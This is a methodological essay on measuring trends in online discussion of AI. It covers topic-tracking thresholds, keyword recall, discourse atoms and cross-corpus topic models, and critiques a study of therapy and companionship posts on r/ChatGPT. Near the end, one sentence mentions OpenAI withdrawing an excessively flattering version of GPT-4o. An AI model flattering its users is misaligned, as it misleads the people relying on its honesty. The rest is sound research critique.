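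For splits and merges, Oliveira and Figueira relied on human judgments of real tweets. Their method, BERTilda, published in August 2026, measures how posts flow between topics in neighbouring windows. Outflow is the fraction of an old topic's posts that lie closest to a given new topic. Inflow is the fraction of a new topic's posts that lie closest to a given old one. A post counts only if its similarity to the topic is at least 0.40. The program links two topics if their similarity is at least 0.70 and both flows are at least 30%, and then applies these rules:

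| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Continues | One successor, with similarity of at least 0.90 and both flows at least 50% |
| Splits | Two or more successors, with total outflow of at least 70% and inflow of at least 50% for each |
| Merges | Two or more predecessors, with total inflow of at least 70% and outflow of at least 50% for each |
| Disappears | No successor, or total outflow or inflow below 40% |
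| Unclear | Anything else |

In the sample of 120 cases, a majority of the annotators confirmed 87% of the continuations, 80% of the disappearances, 77% of the splits and 67% of the merges. All three annotators confirmed only 37% of the splits and 40% of the merges. A simpler version of BERTilda that follows posts only forwards did slightly better on splits (83%) and merges (71%) but much worse on disappearances (56%), so the backward comparison mainly helps to recognise disappearances. Because every case came from BERTilda's output, the test can't measure how many splits and merges BERTilda missed.

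Oliveira and Figueira also varied five of the thresholds one at a time. Average precision, the share of detected events that annotators confirmed, stayed between 66% and 72%, which they take as a sign that the results don't depend on one setting. But the default thresholds had scored higher, at 77.5%. Either the defaults suit these 120 cases unusually well, or the two calculations differ in a way the paper doesn't explain. The labels also changed, with the number of disappearances ranging from 29 to 43 and merges from 18 to 30.

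A small example shows how one threshold can end a topic. Suppose that a topic on AI and jobs has 100 posts in each of two windows, and that the similarity between the old and new versions is 0.92. Only the minimum similarity for counting a post changes:

| Minimum similarity | Outflow | Inflow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 55% | 60% | Continues |
| 0.45 | 41% | 46% | Unclear |
| 0.50 | 28% | 32% | Disappears |

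With a linking threshold of 0.40, the chart has one steady line. At 0.50, outflow is too low for a link, so the old line drops to zero and a new one starts at full height, although the posts and topics are the same as at 0.40. Someone using the 0.50 chart to find when people began to worry about jobs would choose the second window.

### Checks for posts about AI

Real posts about AI come without known topics, but analysts can still test how much a trend depends on their model. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, published unusually thorough checks for 270,929 Reddit posts and comments about AI in education. They fitted LDA with 18 topics using six random seeds. Matched topics from different runs had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.34, meaning they shared only about half of their top words. Clustering methods also give different results from run to run. According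 to *TriTopic* (2026), which introduces a rival method, runs of standard programs such as BERTopic often score only about 0.72 for agreement on how to group texts, where 1 means identical groups.

The number of topics is just as uncertain. Yüce and colleagues chose 18 topics partly for their coherence, but the average coherence with 18 topics exceeded that with 15 by no more than the typical variation between seeds. When they asked BERTopic for six different numbers of topics, five of the requests produced exactly the same five topics. This is weak evidence that the corpus has five main topics, because they used the same seed and minimum cluster size (541 posts) each time. An analyst using BERTopic should vary the minimum cluster size as well as the requested number of topics.

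Small changes to the corpus can also change the topics. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018), in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, found that removing 50 of 6,638 documents could alter LDA's topics considerably, even with a fixed seed. Yüce and colleagues refitted their model after removing the 6.5% of records that had little to do with generative AI in education. Matched topics had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31, barely lower than between runs with different seeds, so randomness in the fitting could account for most of the change. The topic on AI detection and false accusations kept 22 of its 25 top words, but the topic on job displacement by AI, with 1% of the records, merged into a broader one on career anxiety. The second model therefore had no separate job displacement topic to chart.

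An analyst can test whether a model recovers a known topic by adding posts about that topic to the corpus being studied. In a corpus with 10,000 posts a month about AI, the analyst could add 100 posts about layoffs from another forum in January and increase the number steadily to 300 in December. If the model works, one topic should contain most of the added posts, and its share of the corpus should roughly triple. The added posts should be about as hard to separate from the rest as the topic of interest, because finding posts on an unrelated subject such as cooking would prove little. In a second test, the analyst could add 100 posts every month to check whether the model produces a rise where there is none. Morse and colleagues ran a similar check for drift by resampling a single month of Reddit comments.

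The trend matters more than the word lists. With ten seeds and three topic counts, an analyst gets 30 versions of the trend line for jobs. To find the jobs topic in each run without looking at the charts, they can label a few hundred posts about jobs by hand and use the topic, or topics, that contain most of them. If the line rises in 28 of the 30 versions, the rise hardly depends on these settings, but if it rises in only 17, the rise probably does depend on them.

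Methods for dating changes in a discussion also need to be tested on texts where the dates are known. Yüce and colleagues looked for changepoints in their monthly topic shares. Two methods, set to find two changepoints, both placed them in September 2023 and July 2024. A third method, which estimates the number of changepoints from the data, found none at any setting they tried. They concluded that the discussion had shifted gradually.

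Thirty lines that agree can still all be wrong in the same way, so the last check has to use evidence from outside the model, such as human labels. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (2020) compares estimated trends with trends in human labels. A model given keywords for each topic followed the rise in texts about criminal procedure much better than a version of LDA without them. For posts about AI, an analyst could label 100 random posts from each of several months. A share of 10% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the labels could confirm a rise to 30% but not to 13%.

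## Choosing which texts count as discussion of AI

Every study of AI discussion starts from a selection rule, such as a list of words, hashtags, forums or accounts. Labelling a random sample of the selected posts can show whether a topic model sorted them correctly, but not whether the rule selected the right posts. If a search misses half of the posts about AI and jobs, those posts are missing from both the model's input and the sample that people check. A rule that works better in some years than in others can also produce a trend in the results when the discussion itself has not changed.

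### Newspapers and verified accounts

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used 47 search terms to study how people make sense of AI. Some terms name a technique ("machine learning", "neural net"), others name a product ("self-driving car", "virtual assistant"), and 15 refer to the idea of a machine with a mind or feelings ("digital mind", "machine emotion").

The search terms matched 530,445 articles from January 2018 to June 2024 in ProQuest, a newspaper database. The researchers dropped texts that were very short, badly scanned or not in English, which left 371,312. They kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, because news articles often cover several subjects. This text averaged 84 of an article's 789 words. They also collected 1,391,195 tweets by verified accounts, averaging 24 words each, from January 2018 to 20 April 2023, shortly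 before Twitter closed its research interface.

Because the list includes "robot" and "bot", the resulting topics cover robot vacuum cleaners, knee replacements by surgical robots, RoboCop and abusive Twitter accounts. This breadth suits a study of everything people associate with AI, but the total volume of such texts would rise whenever a vacuum cleaner maker ran a campaign.

Anthis and colleagues checked two of their choices. Models fitted to complete newspaper articles gave similar results but fewer topics specific to AI, as expected, since nine tenths of the words were further from the mentions of AI. Models fitted to tweets from unverified accounts also gave similar results, with more noise. Neither check changed the search terms, so the results could still depend heavily on them.

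Restricting the corpus to verified accounts may also affect its last months. For years Twitter verified mainly public figures, journalists and organisations, but in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, it began to sell verification to anyone. If the search counted paying users as verified, the mix of accounts changed just when a researcher would look for ChatGPT's effect. Using only accounts that already had the badge in 2021 would avoid this.

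### Topics made from word vectors

Instead of LDA or BERTopic, Anthis and colleagues used discourse atoms, which are topics built from the embeddings of words. They first computed an embedding for every word in the corpus. An algorithm then looked for a small set of vectors, the atoms, from which it could approximately rebuild all the others:

embedding of word w ≈ Σ a(w, j) × atom j

Nearly all the weights a(w, j) are zero, so each word is a mixture of only a few atoms. "Bot", for example, might combine an atom about customer service with one about online abuse and one about machines. The k-SVD algorithm holds the atoms fixed while it finds the few that best rebuild each word. It then adjusts each atom to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps. It resembles k-means, except that k-means would put "bot" in a single cluster.

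An atom lies in the same space as the words, so its nearest words can describe it. One atom from the tweets lies near "displace", "displaced" and "wages", and the researchers labelled it "Job Replacement". They write that LDA typically loses coherence beyond ten to 20 topics, while the number of atoms can reach 100 or 200. That limit for LDA is too low as a general rule, since Blei, Ng and Jordan found readable topics in a 100-topic model of news reports, but tweets of 24 words give LDA much less text per document.

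An atom describes words, not texts, so measuring attention to it takes another step. For 36 topics from the tweets, the study's appendix charts the relative frequency over time of up to 50 words, made up of the 25 nearest words that occur more than 100 times in the corpus and the 25 nearest that occur more than 1,000 times. These charts show changes in the use of certain words, which may differ from changes in the share of tweets about a subject.

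Common words can dominate such a line. The five words nearest to the topic "Art" are "music", "paintings", "artists", "turns" and "converts", presumably because people tweet about programs that turn photographs into paintings. Under this rule, a tweet about a self-driving car that turns left would count towards "Art".

A word can also count towards several topics. "Elon Musk" is among the five nearest words for both "Tesla" and "Tech Leaders". In 2022 Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter, arguing that too many of its accounts were bots. Since "bots" is a search term, tweets about that dispute would have entered the corpus and pushed up the Tesla line, even if interest in Tesla's cars and robots stayed the same. Removing each line's most frequent words one at a time and redrawing the line after each removal would reveal such effects.

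The charts can't show topic drift either. A single set of embeddings covers the whole period, so "chatbot" has the same position in 2018 as in 2023, even if its meaning changed.

### What interviews can confirm

To learn what the topics meant to people in the field, Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. There were 44 interviewees, 13 of whom took part both times. The researchers found them through the public attendee lists of AI events on LinkedIn. Half lived in the United States and 77% were men. The researchers used topics from early versions of the models as prompts, and interviewees could also raise their own subjects.

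The researchers used the interviews to organise the topics around three debates. The first is about whether AI comes from rules that experts write or emerges from data and computing power. The second is about whether an AI system is a tool or more like a coworker, and the third is about whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

Interviews are useful for revealing opposite positions within one topic. "Bias" is a topic in both corpora. One professor said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI", and blamed bad data. A manager said that developers can't use the data as an excuse. Both would use much the same words in a tweet, so a rise in the "Bias" topic could reflect growing concern about bias or growing impatience with the topic.

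Interviews are a weaker check on the topics themselves. Someone who recognises job replacement as a debate in the field confirms that the label makes sense, but not that the tweets containing the topic's words are about jobs. People have to read the tweets to check that. Anthis and colleagues read the texts most representative of each topic, but those are also the texts most likely to fit it. The interview prompts also came from the topics, so it is unsurprising that the interviewees talked about them. Subjects that several interviewees raised unprompted, and for which the model had no topic, would be more informative.

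The interviews are also weak evidence of trends. More interviewees said in 2023 than in 2021 that they found it hard to keep up with the field. But 14 of the 27 people interviewed in 2023 had not responded to the same invitation two years earlier, and people who were willing to talk only after ChatGPT came out may have been unusually struck by it. Comparing only the 13 who took part twice would remove this problem but leave a very small group. Either way, the interviews can't confirm a change among verified Twitter users, let alone the public. The researchers call their study exploratory and don't claim that their sample is representative.

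### When people change their words

The search terms could distort the trends more. The published list includes "big data" and "large language model" but not "AI", "ChatGPT" or the abbreviation "LLM". A tweet that said only "ChatGPT wrote my cover letter" would not have entered the corpus.

This gap affects newspapers less. A 789-word article about ChatGPT will nearly always contain "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", but a 24-word tweet may not. In the study's table of selected topics, the topics about GPT-4, OpenAI and large language models all come from the newspapers. That could be because the tweets stop less than five months after ChatGPT's release, but the missing terms would have had the same effect.

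How many posts a search finds depends on its recall, the fraction of relevant posts that it catches, and its precision, the fraction of caught posts that are relevant:

posts found = relevant posts × recall / precision

The recall and precision of a fixed word list change as people's vocabulary changes. Suppose that people write 10,000 posts a month about AI and jobs and 10,000 about self-driving cars in both 2018 and 2024, and that every post the list catches is relevant. The list catches 80% of the posts about cars in both years, but its recall for posts about jobs falls from 60% to 30% because by 2024 people write "LLM" or the name of a product instead.

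| | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about jobs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts about jobs that the list catches | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Posts about cars that the list catches | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| True share of jobs | 50% | 50% |
| Measured share of jobs | 43% | 27% |

The chart would show that concern about jobs had fallen by half in volume and by 16 points in share, although only people's words had changed. No topic model could correct this, because the missing posts are not in its data.

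The term "big data" went out of fashion on Twitter. In *Cultural Motifs of Big Data in User-Generated Content*, Knorr, Niekler and Pentzold (2026) collected posts containing the term from about three weeks around each of its two busiest moments each year. After cleaning, they had 191,356 tweets from 2015, 83,064 from 2018 and 47,311 from 2020. Pentzold and Knorr (2023) had already called the term an "obsolete keyword" in *When data became big*.

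It is less clear whether people switched to other words. Use of the term did not fall on Reddit over the same years. Knorr and colleagues found 227 threads there from 2015 and 553 from 2020. Much of the Twitter material came from companies and automated accounts, and Twitter removed many of the automated accounts in 2018, so some of the fall may reflect a drop in spam. But Knorr and colleagues point out that related debates can go on without the term, for example under "predictive policing" or "microtargeting".

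As a keyword falls out of use, the apparent mood of a discussion can change as well as its size. In the posts about big data, the theme of negative consequences overtook the theme of a revolution in society towards the end of 2017, just before the number of tweets fell by half. If marketers switched to "AI" while critics of data collection kept the old term, the remaining posts would be more critical on average even if nobody had changed their mind. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of critical posts also rose.

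Adding new terms to the list helps but can lower its precision. "LLM" is also the abbreviation for a Master of Laws, and in 2018 most people who wrote it probably meant the degree. A search for "LLM" would therefore find many posts from before language models were widely discussed, which would make the later rise in discussion of them look smaller than it was.

A better approach is to measure recall year by year. The analyst can draw posts without using the list, label them by hand, and calculate the share of those about AI that contain a listed term. In the example above, dividing 3,000 by a recall of 30% gives the true count of 10,000. The posts should come from general forums, even though few will be relevant. People in a forum devoted to AI have less need to name the subject, so recall may be lower there.

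### Hashtags, forums and accounts

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, selected tweets by the hashtags users had given them, such as #EthicalAI. They collected 539,743 English-language tweets from 2015 to 2022. One language model summarised each tweet in key phrases, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar phrases. A second language model then arranged the groups in a hierarchy with seven main topics and 64 detailed ones. More than 90% of the tweets fell under "Legal & Ethical". Tweet volume was low until 2016, peaked in early 2020, dipped, and then stayed fairly stable.

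The 90% figure is weak evidence of what concerns the public, because the researchers chose the tweets for being about ethics. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they miss tweets without the hashtags, and those tweets probably differ in kind. A conference organiser has a reason to add #EthicalAI, while someone angry about an automated rejection letter is more likely to complain without a hashtag. The researchers suggest that the pandemic drew attention away from AI ethics in 2020. It may have, but the number of tweets they collected would also have fallen if people had kept discussing the subject without the hashtags.

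Their account of how the discussion evolved has a different fault, because the method excluded topics that had already appeared. It therefore had to show something new every year, even if people kept discussing the same things. The method starts from "Internet", the leading topic of January 2015, and picks five topics close to it in meaning. It then uses the most recent of these to pick five more in the following year, and so on. By 2022 it had reached "Neuromuscular Network" and "Molecular Biology", which the paper connects with advances in biology that year. Wang and McCallum warned of this kind of drift, using the imagined example of a topic that moves from birds to quantum mechanics.

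Selecting whole forums avoids the need for keywords. Yang, Han and Diesner (2025), in *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, analysed 26 subreddits about AI from 2005 to early 2023 and sorted their topics into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Vanishing | Self-driving |
| Resurgent | Civilization and AI |
| Ephemeral | Metaverse |
| Emerging | Workplace replacement |

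They also measured how widely the discussions spread, how deep the reply chains were and how controversial the discussions were. Vanishing and ephemeral topics lacked all three qualities, while most emerging and resurgent topics were positively correlated with at least one.

Selecting posts by forum has an advantage over using a word list, because it counts posts whether they say "LLM" or "neural network". But a topic can decline in these 26 forums while growing on Reddit as a whole, as would happen if people interested in self-driving cars left for a forum outside the set. The set also leaves out people who discuss AI in forums about teaching, nursing or law. The label "emerging" is provisional, since a topic that was rising in early 2023 might have turned out to be ephemeral with another year of data.

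The choice of forums affects which topics seem important. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found that r/technology and r/ArtificialIntelligence concentrated on technical advances, while r/Futurology and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for stock traders, took more interest in social effects. If one of the technical forums doubles in size, the share of social topics across all four will fall, even if no forum's mix of topics changes. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), which applied keywords within forums for artists and other creative workers, also reports that the prominence of talk about tools depended partly on which communities it included. An analyst can separate changes in forum size from changes in what each forum discusses by charting the forums separately or giving each a fixed weight.

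Searching all of Reddit for many terms reaches people whom a list of forums would miss. In early 2026 an analyst searched for 40 phrases, including "AI alignment", "EU AI Act" and "AI replace jobs", and kept 6,374 posts from just over a month. The posts formed 23 interpretable clusters, the largest containing about 10% of them. The most negative clusters concerned immediate problems such as job losses, AI-generated spam and cheating in schools, rather than human extinction. The analyst concluded that discussion of AI safety on Reddit is fragmented.

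Some of that fragmentation comes from the search, because phrases about regulation, employment and technical research return posts about all three. The phrase "AI replace jobs" also favours worried posts over posts by people whose work AI has made easier. The analyst could test the conclusion by dropping a few phrases at a time and checking which clusters remain.

Selecting texts by account gives a view of an elite. A 2025 project started with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts known for serious discussion of AI and followed the links between accounts to find others influential in that network. A language model summarised the views of about 740 accounts, and the summaries fell into five camps. One hopes to make advanced AI safe through institutions and engineering, another wants a moratorium, a third wants to build as fast as possible, a fourth favours openly available models, and the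 last doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI.

These camps describe the people whom the starting accounts follow, directly or through a few intermediate accounts. The project also excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, so it left out the accounts with the largest audiences. Its sample would also be unsuitable for measuring trends, because it took at most the latest 1,000 tweets from each account, going back no further than March 2023. An account that posts 100 tweets a month would contribute only its last ten months, while one that posts ten a month would contribute everything since March 2023. A chart of monthly volume would therefore rise towards the present even if every account had posted at a constant rate.

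### One set of topics for two corpora

No selection rule reaches everyone, so researchers often compare corpora. Anthis and colleagues found relatively more topics about components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, in newspapers, and relatively more about social issues on Twitter. But they had fitted the topics of each corpus separately. In their published selection, eight labels occur in both corpora, and for three of these the five nearest words have nothing in common:

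| Label | Newspapers | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | discrimination, racial, stereotypes, unconscious, racism | bias, biases, inequalities, consequences, inequities |
| Efficiency | resilient, efficient, cost-effective, equitable, sustainable | efficiency, performance, operational efficiency, productivity, efficiencies |
| Job Replacement | beings, machines, replace, work alongside, displacing | displace, displaced, lose their, wages, being replaced |

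"Job Replacement" is clearly the same subject in different words, but "Efficiency" may well cover two subjects, one close to sustainability and the other to business operations. If so, comparing how much newspapers and Twitter users discuss efficiency would be meaningless.

Topics from separate models can fail to match for several reasons. Topic numbers are arbitrary, as they are for separately fitted time windows. One model may have a single topic for jobs while the other has separate topics for layoffs and hiring. A matching program can pair topics to minimize the total distance within pairs, but if it must pair every topic, it will also pair those with no counterpart.

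*Dynamic Topic Modeling for Cross-Corpus Temporal Analysis*, published in November 2026, builds the match into the model. The researchers first fit one dynamic embedded topic model to all the corpora together, giving each corpus equal weight so that the largest doesn't dominate. They then freeze these shared topics and let each corpus s adjust them by an offset Δ:

embedding of topic k in corpus s at time t = α(k, t) + Δ(s, k, t)

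The offsets start at zero. One penalty keeps them small, and another keeps them from changing abruptly between periods. This design makes topic 7 the same topic in every corpus, although its words can differ.

The researchers tested the model on texts from 1922 to 2019 in American magazines and newspapers, the *Harvard Business Review*, and the *International Labour Review*, using 20 topics and five-year periods. For each topic in one corpus, they checked whether the closest topic in another corpus had the same number, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. They also paired the topics as closely as possible and measured the average distance between them, where 0 means identical and 1 means no words in common.

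| Method | Closest topic has the same number | Distance after pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | not applicable | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Shared topics, offsets with penalties | 97.5% | 0.17 |
| Shared topics, offsets without penalties | 33.8% | 0.47 |
| Shared topics, then free refitting for each corpus | 17.9% | 0.57 |

The 97.5% mostly reflects the strength of the penalties. When both penalties were a tenth as strong, the figure was 47.1%, and if they were infinitely strong, it would be 100%, because the topics would be identical. The result shows that the model keeps topics together, but not that readers would recognise topic 7 as one subject in all three corpora. The researchers leave that test to future work.

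On the magazines and newspapers, the shared topics predicted unseen text clearly worse than separate models did, with a perplexity of 7,897 compared with about 6,450. On the two journals, they predicted it somewhat better.

In one example, a topic about the economy had "depression" peaking around the 1930s in all three corpora, but its distinctive words were "customer" and "revenue" in the business journal and "wage" and "worker" in the labour journal. The model might similarly show that a shared topic on AI and jobs is about productivity in newspapers and layoffs on Twitter. Nobody has yet shown that the model works on tweets, which are far shorter than the passages of up to 500 words in this test. Five-year periods would also be too long for a subject that changed within months of ChatGPT's release.

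A shared model also assumes that every topic exists in every corpus. The newspapers in Anthis and colleagues' study yielded a topic about the 2023 Hollywood strike, which began after the last of the tweets. A shared model would still produce a Twitter version of this topic, based on hardly any tweets. An analyst should therefore cut both corpora to the same dates and report how many texts from each corpus support each topic. Differences in recall would still distort the comparison. If the search terms caught 90% of newspaper articles about ChatGPT but only 40% of tweets about it, ChatGPT would appear to be discussed more than twice as often in newspapers as on Twitter, even if the true rates were equal.

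## Three years of posts about ChatGPT on Reddit

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied a whole subreddit instead of selecting posts by keyword. The subreddit opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025, leaving out deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. Most users posted only once, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few regulars can't account for the trends. But most people who posted in 2025 had not posted in 2023, so a trend may reflect a change in who was posting rather than a change in individuals' views.

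The study's two main findings are that people gradually came to treat ChatGPT as an ordinary product, and that posts about using it for therapy or companionship multiplied after OpenAI released the GPT-4o model in May 2024. The evidence for both trends is good, but the evidence that GPT-4o started the second one is much weaker.

### From posts to features

Dai and colleagues found their topics with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable parts. The input here is the embedding of a post's title and text. For each post, the network computes a score, called an activation, for each of 128 features. It keeps the four highest activations, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the embedding from what remains:

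embedding of post x ≈ b + Σ a(x, i) × d(i)

Here a(x, i) is the activation of feature i, d(i) is that feature's direction in the embedding space, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared distance between the real and rebuilt embeddings. Since each post gets only four features, this distance is smallest when each feature captures something many posts share. Discourse atoms rebuild word embeddings in much the same way, but this network rebuilds embeddings of whole posts, so researchers can count how many posts have a feature.

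The features start out as directions without names. To name each feature, the researchers showed the language model gpt-4.1-mini some posts that strongly activated the feature and some that didn't, and asked what set the first group apart. They kept the best of three suggested descriptions. They then kept 86 features and dropped 42: 14 about images and video, 14 about product releases, nine that were too generic (such as jokes) and five that applied to very few posts.

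Finally, gpt-4.1-mini classified each post as fitting or not fitting each description. It did this three times, and the majority result became the label. The trend lines are based on counts of these labels, so a post can belong to any number of features and the shares don't have to add up to 100%.

Dai and colleagues don't report comparing the labels with human judgments, and this omission matters most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 0.5% of posts throughout, a measured rise from 0.7% to 3.0% would correspond to a true rise from about 0.2% to 2.5%. The increase in percentage points would be the same, but the share would have grown about twelvefold instead of fourfold, so multiples are less reliable than differences here.

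The researchers checked whether other methods gave similar features. Of the 128 features, 83 matched one-to-one with clusters from k-means, and 76 matched one-to-one with results from principal component analysis, an older method of finding the main directions in data. Two features counted as a match if they agreed better than randomly shuffled ones, which is a low bar. Still, all three methods found a therapy feature.

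### Fitting bends and slopes

For each feature, Dai and colleagues calculated the daily share of posts, left out December 2022, and smoothed the series with a 30-day rolling average. They then looked for changepoints, which in this study are dates when the slope of a line changes. The line has the form

λ(t) = β + Σ γ(j) × max(0, t − τ(j))

where λ(t) is the fitted share on day t, β is the starting level, τ(j) is the date of release j and γ(j) is the change in slope on that date. The max term is zero until the release and then grows by one a day. For example, a line that stays at 0.7% until 13 May 2024 and then gains 0.004 percentage points a day reaches 3.0% at the end of November 2025.

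The line can bend only on the dates of twelve OpenAI releases, from the ChatGPT API (a way for other programs to use the model) in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. For each number of bends, the program finds the best set of dates. It stops when one more bend would improve the fit by less than 1%, then removes bends that barely affect the line. As printed, the equation also keeps every line flat until the first release, so the line for a subject already declining in January 2023 could not fall before March.

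To see which changepoints depended on chance, the researchers drew 100 samples of posts from the corpus, with replacement, and repeated the fit on each. They called a changepoint stable if it appeared in at least 50 fits.

A separate test looked for change over the whole period. It fits one straight line, a + bt, and compares its end with its beginning:

relative change = (a + bT) / a

Here T is the length of the period in days. The test checks whether the share grew by more than 10% or shrank by a comparable amount. It allows for the similarity between neighbouring days, which is large because two successive 30-day averages share 29 days of posts. With 86 features, a result needed a p-value below about 0.0006 to pass.

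For features that peaked early or late in the period, the test starts or ends at the peak. The companionship result, for example, covers the rise to April 2025 and leaves out what followed. This is a reasonable way to describe a rise, but choosing the end date after looking at the data makes the change look larger.

### What fell and what rose

All the changes in this table passed the slope test:

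| Posts about | January 2023 | November 2025 | Fitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for AI tools | 5.8% (July 2023) | 2.2% | × 0.28 |
| Access, versions and pricing | 5.3% | 2.5% | × 0.29 |
| Login problems | 2.0% | 1.6% | × 0.37 |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% | × 0.18 |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% | × 0.19 |
| Predictions about future development | 5.6% | 1.7% | × 0.28 |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% | × 0.20 |
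| Memory and data saving | 0.8% | 3.1% | × 3.8 |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% | × 1.7 |
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% | × 5.1 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | × 4.8 |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% | × 3.0 |

The fitted changes can be misleading because a straight line may not match a curved trend at its ends. For example, posts about login problems fell by a fifth between the two months shown, but the fitted line falls by 63%.

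Dai and colleagues describe the first seven rows as "domestication", a term from the sociology of technology for how something new becomes part of everyday life. Early users asked how to get access, compared ChatGPT with Google and speculated about its future, while later users wanted to search their old chats or switch off a feature. Programming and education may have fallen because people stopped finding these uses remarkable or moved to more specialised subreddits, as the researchers acknowledge. The falls therefore don't show that people stopped using ChatGPT for them.

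The content of the posts under some features also changed. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% to 26%, while the share reporting that it didn't work as expected grew from 17% to 32%. Posts containing "bot" or "chatbot" fell from 3.0% of the forum to 1.3%, but the share of these discussing chatbots' psychological effects rose from 1% to 24%. The overall decline therefore obscures an increase in posts about those effects, from about 0.03% to 0.3% of the forum.

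Therapy and companionship overlap little. The therapy feature covers 2,253 posts and the companionship feature 2,926, but only 364 posts have both. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone also told a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 5% of those about companionship alone. The companionship posts were more likely to name the chatbot, raise the question of whether it was conscious or include complaints that its quality had recently dropped.

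The researchers also compared the two groups' vocabulary and found that "explicitly" occurs 2,709 times in 2,561 companionship posts but only 24 times in 1,889 therapy posts. People don't normally use the word that often, so a few posts may repeat it many times, or text from another step of the analysis may have got into the data. Reading the posts that contain the word would show which explanation is right.

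### The week GPT-5 arrived

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Of the 4,898 posts on the forum from 7 to 14 August, 1,332 were complaints that expressed frustration with a product version, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported lost conversations. Dai and colleagues conclude that at least 30.5% of these complaints (406 posts) involved emotional engagement.

They reached that figure by adding two groups of complaints. The first was 164 complaints that also had the therapy or companionship label. The second was 242 identified through narrower features found within the complaints. Of these, 169 criticised emotional limits on the models or described companion-like relationships, and 73 expressed grief or emotional loss over missing conversations. The last group could include someone mourning the only draft of a novel, so "at least" is too strong. The 164 posts with a direct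 label make up 12.3% of the complaints.

The paper compares the 30.5% with the roughly 2% of ChatGPT use that concerns relationships or emotional matters, and treats the gap as some evidence of how much these uses matter to people. It is fairer to compare the complaints with the forum's posts overall. Therapy and companionship together covered no more than about 7% of posts even in their highest months, so by the stricter count they were nearly twice as common among the complaints as among posts in those months. Some excess is unsurprising, because the people most attached to a model have the most reason to object when it disappears.

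### Whether GPT-4o started the rise

The lines for therapy, companionship and personal stories of positive impact all bend upwards on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. But the lines could bend only on release dates, so a change that began on any other day would also appear to start with a release.

On the list, GPT-4o falls between the GPT Store on 10 January 2024 and Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July. A rise that began at any time between about mid-March and late June would therefore be closer to GPT-4o's date than to either of the others. But Dai and colleagues' longer list has other events in those months, including access without an account on 1 April, a model update on 11 April and ChatGPT's memory feature on 29 April. Memory lets a chatbot refer back to what someone told it weeks earlier, which could easily encourage people to confide in it.

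Smoothing makes GPT-4o and memory especially hard to separate. The paper doesn't state whether the 30-day average was centred on each day or covered the 30 days up to it. If it covered the 30 days up to each day, the default in common software, a steady rise would appear to start about two weeks late. A rise that began with memory on 29 April would then appear to start around 13 May, the day GPT-4o came out. A centred average wouldn't shift the date, but it would spread a sudden change over a month.

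The data also limit how precisely anyone could date the change. The forum averaged 125 posts a day, so a share of 0.7% is about one therapy post a day. Distinguishing a new trend from a few busy days takes weeks of counts.

The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because every sample was limited to the same twelve dates. If the true cause wasn't among them, most samples could still show a bend at the same wrong date. The bootstrap does suggest that the result doesn't depend on a handful of posts, since the bend at GPT-4o's release appeared in 79 of the 100 samples for therapy and 63 for companionship.

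This seems to have happened a year later. Posts about companionship, naming ChatGPT and AI consciousness all peaked in April 2025. The only release on the list that spring is o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, which has no obvious connection with companionship. A likelier cause is OpenAI's withdrawal of an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o on 29 April. The withdrawal is on the longer list but was not one of the twelve candidates.

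In their footnotes, Dai and colleagues write that they make no formal causal claims and that a full causal analysis would need further checks and strong assumptions. They also give the memory feature as an example of a related release. But they make a stronger claim in their introduction, where they write that emotional engagement "appears to be driven in large part by the GPT-4o model".

A simple check would be to use unsmoothed counts and let the lines bend in any week. If the best-fitting date were still in mid-May, the case for GPT-4o would be stronger, though memory would remain a possible explanation. There might also be no clear date, as one of Yüce and colleagues' methods found for posts about AI in education. A comparison with posts about a rival chatbot would also help, because a similar rise in spring 2024 would suggest a wider change in how people use chatbots.

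### Posting about ChatGPT and using it

People don't post about most of their use of ChatGPT, because it doesn't seem worth posting about. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025 and put companionship and social-emotional issues at 1.9% of messages. On r/ChatGPT, therapy and companionship together account for 3.5% of posts over the three years. Messages and posts are different units, but the comparison suggests that these subjects were somewhat over-represented on the forum.

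The trend is a bigger problem than the level. If ordinary uses became less worth posting about, as the domestication finding suggests, emotional uses would take up a growing share of the forum even if their share of conversations stayed the same. Here is an invented example:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Emotional conversations | 20,000 (2%) | 80,000 (2%) |
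| Posts about emotional uses | 20 | 80 |
| Posts about other uses | 980 | 980 |
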